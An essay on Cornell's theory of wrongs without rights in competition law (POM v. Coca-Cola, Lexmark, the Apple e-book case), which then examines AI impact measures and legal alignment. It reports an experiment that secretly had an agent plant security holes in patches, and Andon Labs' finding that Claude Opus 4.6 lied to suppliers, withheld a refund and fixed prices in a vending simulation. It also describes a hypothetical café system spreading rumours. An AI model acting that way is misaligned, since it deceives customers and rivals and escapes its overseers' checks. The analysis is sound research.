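Cornell's main example is a juice that Coca-Cola sold under its Minute Maid brand. The words "pomegranate blueberry" stood out on the label, but the juice was 99.4% apple and grape and only 0.3% pomegranate. POM Wonderful, which sells real pomegranate juice, sued for misleading advertising. Coca-Cola answered that its label followed federal food regulations. In 2014 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the suit to go ahead, though a jury later found for Coca-Cola. The label said nothing about POM, and the people it allegedly misled were shoppers. Cornell still thinks POM had a complaint of its own,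 because it was losing customers to a rival that was misleading them.

The usual explanation is that the law lets competitors sue solely to protect consumers, because they have the money and motive to do it. Cornell replies that American law has lawsuits of that kind. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue someone who has defrauded the government. The damages depend on the government's loss, the government can take over the case, and the person who sued gets a share of the money recovered. By contrast, POM controlled its own case, and any damages would have depended on its own losses. Coca-Cola was also allowed to argue that POM had itself misled consumers, which would be an odd defence if only the consumers mattered.

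### Too much or too little

Cornell then asks which right of POM's the label could have violated. He uses the right to a house as his model of a successful explanation. The right belongs to the owner and not to her neighbour, it has uses besides identifying wrongs, and a burglary can fairly be described as the owner losing control of her house. He argues that every right POM might claim fails one of these tests.

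Something like a property right in its customers would give POM far too much power, even if the Supreme Court was right to try a similar idea in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918). The International News Service had copied the Associated Press's First World War reports and sold them to its own newspapers. The Court called the news "quasi property", meaning that each agency could treat it as property against the other but not against the public. But an owner can exclude people and give them permission. POM could not have objected if Coca-Cola had won the same customers with real pomegranate juice, and it could not have given Coca-Cola permission to mislead them.

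POM might instead have a right that its competitors follow the rules. Cornell thinks players of a board game have such a right because they have agreed with one another to play by the rules. He doubts that a market works the same way, and he cites *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) as evidence. Lexmark sold printers and toner cartridges, and other companies refurbished and resold its used cartridges. Static Control supplied those companies with parts, including a microchip that made the cartridges work again. It alleged that Lexmark had misled customers into thinking the law required them to return empty cartridges to Lexmark. A trial judge thought Static Control's loss was too remote, but the Supreme Court let it sue even though it was not Lexmark's direct competitor.

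If the right were based on a shared commitment, each party would hold it against the other. Cornell finds it hard to see what complaint Lexmark would have if Static Control misled its own customers, the refurbishers. Extending the right to everyone in the market would mean Lexmark had also wronged an unrelated fast-food chain. The right would also cover too much, because a company has no complaint when a rival's dishonest advertisement hurts only the rival.

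Cornell also considers a right that everyone who benefits from the market do their part by obeying its rules. Millions of people would hold that right, so it cannot explain why POM in particular has a grievance. It also misdescribes the loss, because POM could lose sales without Minute Maid gaining any. The label might, for example, confuse some shoppers so much that they buy no juice at all.

That leaves a right not to lose business through a rival's misconduct. Cornell regards this as a placeholder because it only names the injury. His objection is close to Cohen's.

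### The point of the competition

Cornell proposes instead that a competitor is wronged when she suffers a loss because of conduct at odds with the social value of the competition. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, two boxers may each try to win without concern for the other, because a match between considerate boxers would be pointless. The reasons for holding the match justify this permission and also limit it. Businesses have a similar permission because people get better and cheaper goods when rivals do not worry about each other's profits. Misleading shoppers does not serve that purpose, so the permission does not cover it, and an advertiser who does it is responsible for the losses he causes.

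The law of public nuisance already works roughly like this. A public nuisance interferes with the interests of the whole community, but only a person who suffers a different kind of harm from everyone else can sue for damages. In the traditional example, a man digs a trench across a highway. He wrongs the public, and most travellers can only complain to the authorities, but a rider who falls in can sue him, even though the rider has no private right to the highway.

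In *Burgess v. M/V Tamano* (1973), a federal court in Maine used public nuisance to let commercial fishermen and clam diggers sue over an oil spill, but rejected claims from local motels and shops. Public nuisance can therefore explain the fishermen's exception, which the rights account could not. The businesses on Madison Avenue also claimed in public nuisance, but they lost because everyone with a business in the area had suffered the same kind of loss. Cornell's own account does not require a claimant's loss to differ in kind from other people's. He accepts that the dry cleaner used by POM's employees should probably not be able to sue, but he thinks this is for practical reasons or because it is too hard to know what caused the loss.

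A dispute over e-books shows how demanding his account would be for a judge to apply. In 2009 Amazon had 90% of the American e-book market and sold popular titles for $9.99, which publishers hated. Apple, about to launch the iPad, offered publishers contracts that let them set their own prices but required them to match any lower price elsewhere. The matching requirement gave publishers a strong reason to make Amazon let them set prices too, and five of the six largest did so. Government experts found that average prices rose by 23.9% over the following year. In 2015 a federal appeals court held by two votes to one that Apple had broken antitrust law, while the dissenting judge thought it had helped competition by breaking Amazon's hold on the market.

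Cornell does not say who was right. He thinks that whether Apple wronged Amazon depends on whether its conduct was good or bad for the market, not on any right of Amazon's. If so, nobody can know whether Amazon has a grievance until economists settle a question that divided three judges. Lord Justice Fry's doubts in *Mogul* about whether judges can separate fair from unfair competition apply equally here.

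### Replies to Cornell

Some rights theorists would accept that POM has no right and conclude that it has no complaint either. *Response to Long and Barr's Comments*, part of an exchange about antitrust, defends the view that only harms that violate rights can justify state interference. That view is consistent, but it would put much of modern competition law in doubt, including the British ban on cartels like the one in *Mogul*.

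A better reply is that POM did have a right. As an earlier Jotwell review of his 2015 article explains, Cornell uses "rights" for the standing to demand conduct in advance and "wrongs" for the standing to complain afterwards. The American statute on false advertising lets a business sue if it is "likely to be damaged", and a court can order a rival to withdraw an advertisement before anyone loses a customer. By Cornell's own test, that looks like a right. He could say that the court would be enforcing a duty owed to the public, and that the business is merely well placed to raise it. But he rejected a very similar explanation when the claim was for damages.

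Cornell's objection to placeholder rights also seems too strong. People clearly have a right not to be injured by careless drivers, and that right depends on an outcome. A right not to lose customers through a rival's lies gives similar guidance, because the rival can respect it by not lying. Cornell can answer that the pedestrian already had a right over her body, while POM had no prior right over its customers. The disagreement is then about whether every right must concern something the holder controls. Ripstein's version of the rights account requires this, but a more generous version need not.

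Sandy Steel, a legal scholar who reviewed Cornell's 2025 book *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart* for Jotwell, is more willing than Cornell to find a violated right in one example. A worker lies to a customer he dislikes, saying that a closed bridge is open. A colleague overhears, believes it, and later loses time at the bridge while trying to reach a hospital during an asthma attack. Cornell thinks the liar wronged the colleague without violating any right of hers, since he could not have foreseen that she would rely on what he said. Steel suggests that everyone might have a right not to suffer serious distress as a result of a lie. He also finds her complaint much less clear if the worker was only careless, which is some evidence that the lie itself matters, not just the loss that follows from wrongful conduct.

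*Brunswick* raises a different problem. Brunswick's purchases of failing bowling centres cost rival centres money. If the purchases were unlawful because they threatened competition, they were also at odds with the social value of competition, so Cornell's formula seems to make the rivals victims of a wrong. Cornell thinks courts apply limits like Marshall's inconsistently, though he accepts that some of these limits reasonably sort claims into the right kind of lawsuit. He could instead build Marshall's test into his formula, which would leave the rival centres with no complaint.

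### Two starting points

Ripstein and Dworkin assume that people may do as they like, and that a loss needs justifying only if someone has crossed into another person's sphere. Cornell assumes that people must justify every loss they cause, and that competition justifies many of them. Both views allow the second burger stand to open, but they differ on a man who buys the last carton of milk in the shop and pours it down the drain. On Ripstein's account the next customer has no complaint, while Cornell is inclined to think she does.

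Cornell's starting point fits competition better than a strict rights account does. It explains why the newcomer may undercut the older stand but may not lie about its meat. It also supports the Minnesota court's view in *Tuttle v. Buck* that a banker may not open a barber shop merely to ruin a barber, even though the barber had no more right to his customers than POM had to its own. And it explains why Parliament could outlaw cartels that had been lawful once it learned that they were bad for the public. A strict rights account fits *Bradford v Pickles* better, since Pickles was using his own land and nobody claims that his digging was part of a valuable competition.

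The rights account predicts where English courts draw the line on pure economic loss more accurately than Cornell's does, but Cornell's fits the reason Lord Denning gave for drawing it there. The contractors in *Spartan Steel* were careless, no valuable practice licensed their carelessness, and Spartan lost £1,767 because of it. On Cornell's assumptions they seem to have wronged Spartan, so the court must have had some practical reason for refusing the money. Denning said he had one, and the exceptions for fishermen and oil spills are easier to understand if he was right.

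For offence and disappointment, the rights account is more convincing. It explains why Jarvis could recover for his dull holiday and a stranger's disappointed guest could not, and why a father has no complaint when his daughter marries someone he hates. Under Cornell's assumption, the daughter would have to justify causing her father grief. She could say, perhaps rightly, that people are generally happier when they choose their own husbands, but she would be free to marry the man even if fathers chose better.

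## How could an AI system be made to ignore lawful losses?

Rights theorists and Cornell disagree about why the newcomer may take the older burger stand's customers, but they agree that he may. An engineer building an AI system to run the newcomer's stand might give the system that conclusion without settling the reason for it. Researchers have proposed several methods that could do this, though they developed most of them with vases, software or patients in mind rather than competitors.

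### A penalty that adjusts itself

Krakovna and colleagues chose a scaling factor and kept it fixed. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati search for the right size while the system runs. The system proposes several actions, and a panel of weaker overseers, such as smaller AI models, scores each one. The penalty on an action is the total amount by which its scores differ from those of a cautious baseline action. After each step, the weight on the penalty, λ, changes by this rule:

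new λ = old λ + η × (v − α)

Here v is 1 if the last action was a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate the user will tolerate, and η sets how fast λ changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 clean steps to reverse the increase from one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate is at most α, provided, among other things, that the baseline action is never a violation.

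The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. An AI agent wrote three patches of increasing thoroughness for each problem, and about half the time the researchers secretly told it to put a security hole in the most thorough one. The scores came from ten reviews by a weaker model. Always using the most thorough patch solved 29% of the problems but let a hole through in 55% of cases. With a target of 5%, the system let holes through in 5.0% of cases but solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12% for always using the least thorough patch. The results were better in a text adventure game with ethical labels. With a target of 15%, the violation rate was 12.7% instead of 21.5%, and the system earned about as much reward as it did with no penalty.

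The rule controls how often violations happen, but someone has to decide what counts as a violation. The researchers knew which patches had holes because they had ordered them, and the game came with a scheme for labelling 13 kinds of misconduct, including deception and stealing.

Suppose the café system uses the measure that penalizes every change, and its owner counts the false rumour as a violation but not the fair price cut. As before, the system prefers the rumour to the price cut at any positive λ. Each rumour raises λ, and when λ is above about 1.33 the system does nothing. But λ then drifts down, and once it falls below 1.33 the system spreads another rumour. With a 5% target, the mathematical guarantee would hold throughout, even though the system would lie about once every 20 steps, do nothing the rest of the time, and never cut its prices.

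Overman and Bayati allow any overseer that produces a score, so the owner could add one that detects lies. This would help, but the overseer would then distinguish the rumour from the price cut, and λ would only determine how much that distinction counts.

### Lists, questions and a clean carpet

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude, like Naiff and Goel, that a measure of impact needs some notion of value. The most direct way to supply one is to list the parts of the world that count. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) does this for insurers who want to price what AI agents do. A contract lists the parts that count, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and legal commitments. An action has a side effect if, compared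 with doing nothing, it changes at least one of them in a way the agent cannot quickly and cheaply undo by itself.

Under such a contract, the rival café's lost customers would not count, and leaving them out would not require a theory of competition. The rival owner's oven would not count either unless the contract named it, and she has no say in the contract. A message to customers would count equally whether it contained an honest advertisement or a rumour. The contract lists things that a wrongful act might affect, but lawful acts often affect the same things.

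Even when designers have named the victims, a penalty can discourage more than they intend. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies AI agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty for harming that team cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of those asking for help also fell by 7 percentage points. Automatic reports of the errors that earlier actions had caused seemed to help agents find safer ways of doing a favour instead of refusing it. Such reports are possible because software has tests that fail when someone breaks it. A café's takings can't serve as a similar test for unlawful harm, because they fall in the same way whether a rival charges less or lies.

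Another approach is for the system to ask permission. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a system that first assumes it may not change any feature it is unsure about. If it can find a plan that changes none of them, it follows that plan. Otherwise it asks a person which features it may change, choosing its questions to minimize later regret, and it stops work if it cannot avoid the side effects. Lindner and colleagues credit the idea to Zhang, Durfee and Singh.

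This works well in a house with one owner, who can unlock the vase because it is hers. But the café's owner cannot permit the system to smash an oven across the street, and if the system asked the rival, she would lock her profits as well as her oven. The system would therefore have to know whose permission each change requires, or in Hohfeld's terms, who holds the claim. Nobody holds a claim to the customers, so the system would not need the rival's permission to attract them.

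A system could also learn from what people have already done. Rohin Shah, who had doubted that Turner's method could do without information about values, took this approach with Krasheninnikov and other colleagues in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). They observe that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so their algorithm works out which preferences would best explain how the world came to look as it does. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can cross a room by a paved path or a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, people must have been walking around it, so the robot should too. In small test worlds, the 2019 algorithm learned both which side effects to avoid and how people liked things arranged.

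A system could infer some of what people accept from the state of a street of cafés. Intact windows suggest that people avoid breaking them, and a closed café beside a busy new one suggests that people put up with competition. But a system observing Gloucester shortly before 1410 might have found only one grammar school and inferred that the town did not want a second. Thomas More's rival school was lawful, although it disturbed a long-standing arrangement. The method would also learn to accept common wrongs, since a street where everyone drops litter looks like one where people like litter.

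### Harm compared with a default

Instead of penalizing change, a designer could penalize harm, if someone could define it precisely enough. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, compare a person's situation with the one she would have been in if the system had taken some default action. The harm is

harm = expected value of max(U(default) − U(actual), 0)

where U is how well off she is, and the expectation takes account of what actually happened. Gains over the default count as zero, as they do in relative reachability. The system then maximizes U minus λ times the harm.

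Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another drug cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same. But half of the people the second drug kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1 and the first drug's is zero. A system that maximizes survival would rate the drugs equally, while doctors prefer the one that never kills.

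Richens and colleagues prove that any objective based only on actions and outcomes can lead to needless harm once circumstances change, even if it worked in training. They applied their definition of harm to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, built from randomized trials. In the model, a dose somewhat lower than the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. These figures were calculated rather than observed in patients, but they suggest that the definition can matter in practice.

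The result depends on the default, however. In the longer version of *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would be happier with them, but she has not harmed him, so the default must be that she gives him nothing. If Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Similarly, a doctor harms a patient by ignoring the standard treatment, but a passer-by who does nothing does not. Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, but in these examples it follows from what one person owes another.

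Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. They say an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for her than the default. They consider it an advantage that people can disagree about the default. For example, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a dying patient by ending his life at his request may have different defaults. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), takes a 20% tip as the default for a waiter because that is the custom. A customer who leaves less could then harm the waiter, although in law the tip is usually a gift.

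In the café example, the rival's profit falls from 10 to 4 whether the system cuts its prices fairly or spreads the false rumour. If profit is all she cares about, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives these results:

| Default action | Her profit under the default | Harm from the price cut | Harm from the rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Advertise honestly at the old prices | 8 | 4 | 4 |
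| Cut prices fairly | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The two acts count as equally harmful whichever default the designer picks, because both leave the rival with 4. Beckers and colleagues' definition gives the same result, since a default of 10 makes both acts harmful and a default of 4 makes neither harmful. To count the rumour as harmful but not the price cut, the designer has to give each act its own default. The default for the rumour would be doing nothing, and the default for the price cut would be the price cut itself. But a designer who can assign these defaults already knows which act is permitted.

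Richens and colleagues also consider a case in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob is no worse off than if Alice had done nothing, but she has surely harmed him. They count this harm by holding Eve's behaviour fixed and measuring only the direct effect of the theft. Holding the customers' behaviour fixed would have the same fault as Turner's method of exempting people's reactions, because it would excuse the rumour along with the price cut.

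### Lawful conduct as the baseline

Courts also compare what happened with a hypothetical world, but usually one in which the defendant obeyed the law. Yelderman (2020), in *Damages for Privileged Harm*, points out that a comparison with a world in which the defendant had not acted at all would often give the same result. A driver who swerved into oncoming traffic would have left the other driver equally safe by staying in his lane or staying at home. The results differ when the defendant could lawfully have caused some of the same loss, which Yelderman calls "privileged harm".

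In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), a Chicago high school suspended a student without a proper hearing after the principal saw him smoking what looked like marijuana. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the student could not recover for the missed school days if the school would have suspended him anyway after a fair procedure, because the payment would be a windfall. But in *Piacitelli v. Southern Utah State College* (1981), Utah's Supreme Court awarded back pay to an employee dismissed without the procedure required by the contract, even though the college might have been able to dismiss the employee lawfully. Otherwise, the court reasoned, employers could dismiss people first and follow the procedure later, if at all. Yelderman finds that American courts have no consistent rule and seldom explain why they reduce damages in some cases and not in others.

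The café's rumour raises the same problem. If the owner shows that he could have won the same customers by cutting his prices, a court following *Carey* might award the rival nothing for losing them. A penalty designed this way would be zero for lying whenever honest competition would have hurt the rival just as much. Yelderman describes the choice as one between damages that work as a price, where the wrongdoer pays only for the extra loss he caused by breaking the law, and damages that work as a sanction, where the amount jumps as soon as he breaks it.

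The sanction suits an AI system better. The price cut would have a penalty of zero and the rumour a penalty of 6, the rival's whole loss, so the system would cut its prices at any positive λ. Lawful conduct could also replace inaction as the baseline where doing nothing is dangerous, as in the driving example. Lindner and colleagues suggest experts could design a safe policy for such cases, and lawful driving is an obvious candidate. But courts choose between prices and sanctions only after finding that the defendant did wrong, and someone would have to make the same finding before a penalty could depend on lawfulness.

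### Could anyone specify harm completely?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can make an AI system ignore lawful losses. Young treats the true division of situations into harmful and harmless as something outside the system. The entropy of this classification measures how uncertain it is before anyone consults the system's rules, and the mutual information between the classification and the rules measures how much of that uncertainty the rules remove. Young claims as a theorem that the rules always leave some uncertainty, but only sketches the proof, arguing that harm lies outside the system and so must contain information that the system lacks.

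But a system can have access to facts that are set outside it. A council sets the speed limit, yet a car given the limit and its own speed can always determine with certainty whether it is speeding. The proof assumes that a system cannot determine harm this way, which is what it was supposed to show.

Young argues more convincingly that people mean different things by "harm". In the paper's triage example, a doctor can treat one severely injured patient or five with moderate injuries, and people disagree about which choice does less harm. The amount of uncertainty varies from case to case. Nobody doubts that a café may lower its prices, but two federal judges in the same district, ruling within days of each other, disagreed about whether a flood of AI-written novels counts as harm to authors. A specification could therefore be complete enough for cafés but not for publishing.

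Young recommends that AI systems recognize when they are uncertain and act cautiously. This is sensible advice for a system that might injure someone, but if the café system treated every doubtful loss as harm, the rival would keep her customers, who would keep paying more for coffee.

### Giving the system the law

The most obvious way to give an AI system the law's distinction is to have it follow the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing AI systems to follow the rules that would apply to a human in the same position. For example, a system that markets a product would make no fraudulent claims, whether or not the law of fraud applies to AI systems. This design would forbid the café's rumour and allow its price cut without needing a list that names either one. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the paper, is the former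 judge who wrote the opinion rejecting the Porter Ranch businesses' claims.

Kolt and colleagues survey the field and propose research, but they do not show that a system can apply the law reliably. They note that designers must choose a jurisdiction, which could be where the system operates, where its developer is based, or where the people it affects live. The choice matters because a digging robot that cuts off a factory's gas would cause a lawful loss in England but not in France. Kolt and colleagues also warn that legal concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems. This would matter in Minnesota, where, under *Tuttle v. Buck*, the lawfulness of a rival barber shop depends on why its owner opened it.

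A shorter list of basic rights would avoid some of these problems. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) propose using negative human rights, which require others to refrain from acts such as killing or torture. They want principles specific enough to build into a system and widely enough accepted to support international regulation.

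Human rights would cover some wrongs that ordinary law does not. The European Court of Human Rights found that officers at Armley Prison had violated the Wainwrights' rights, although Mrs Wainwright had no remedy under English law. But human rights are too general to settle most disputes between businesses. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects property and reputation, which would cover the rival's oven and perhaps the rumour. It would not obviously cover the juice label that POM Wonderful complained about, which damaged nobody's reputation. And if "property" means whatever the law protects as property, the system would still have to rely on the law to identify it.

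Sometimes the law has no settled answer. A system that writes and sells thousands of romance novels in California cannot find out whether the model behind it was lawful to build, because the courts have not decided. Kolt and colleagues suggest adapting the methods judges use to apply old rules to new cases, though they accept that AI systems cannot yet make the necessary moral judgements well. It would be safer for the system to ask its owner, because the owner, not the system, pays for a wrong guess and can consult a lawyer before deciding whether to take the risk.

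Other losses are clearly lawful but very serious. Suppose a chain's pricing system undercuts the only pharmacy in a remote town until it closes, and the chain later leaves because the town is not worth serving. People would then have to drive an hour to get insulin. Competition law may not apply if the chain is small, and in England a bad motive would not make the price cuts unlawful. Kolt and colleagues regard the law as a "lower bound" on how a system should behave, and expect designers to combine it with other methods.

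An impact measure might be useful as an alarm. The system would follow the law's rules on competition, and a person would review any plan with an unusually large effect, even a lawful one. Over-penalizing would do much less damage in this role, because a false alarm would take a few minutes of someone's time instead of preventing a sale. The alarm would have to ignore ordinary lost customers, or every successful café would set it off. Someone would also have to decide which effects are large enough to matter, but that is easier than deciding which losses are wrongs.

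### What developers tell their models

AI companies already give their models written rules, which are closer to legal standards than to impact measures. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to consider side effects before acting for a user, to be especially careful about those that are hard to reverse, and to act honestly and legally.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces parts of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but does not violate the safety codes that protect other people. It holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do. It also treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that happens through a third party's free actions, so a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lock-picking class to a future burglar. It says Claude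 should also take care over legal actions that moderately harm third parties.

A rival's lost customers could fall under that last rule, which leaves Claude to weigh the costs and benefits. But the constitution's discussion of how people gain power contrasts building better products with fraud, coercion and deception, nearly the same distinction Mill drew in 1859.

Tests by the company Andon Labs suggest that written rules do not guarantee behaviour. In its Vending-Bench simulation, an AI model runs a vending machine business for a year, buying stock from suppliers by email and setting prices. Another version has several models compete at the same location. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which it had told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. The model made about $8,000 from a start of $500, more than any earlier model.

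Some of Opus 4.6's methods were harsh but probably lawful. When a competitor ran short of stock, the model sold it chocolate bars at a large markup, and it refused to tell another competitor who its good suppliers were. Others would have been legal wrongs in a real market. The model promised a customer a refund and never sent it, lied to suppliers about the prices others had offered, and persuaded its competitors to fix prices. Andon Labs saw signs that the model knew it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently with real customers. The instruction also encouraged ruthlessness, but nobody had told the model to lie or form a cartel, and the test scored only its profits.

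An impact measure could have made the price-fixing more attractive. In the café example, suppose the system can agree with its rival to raise both their prices, which increases her profit from 10 to 13 and costs the customers 3. If the measure penalizes only decreases, the penalty is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 for the agreement and 1.5 for the fair price cut. If it penalizes every change, the penalties are 1.5 and 3.5 respectively. If both options earned the same reward, either measure would lead the system to choose the agreement, because it does not take anyone's customers.
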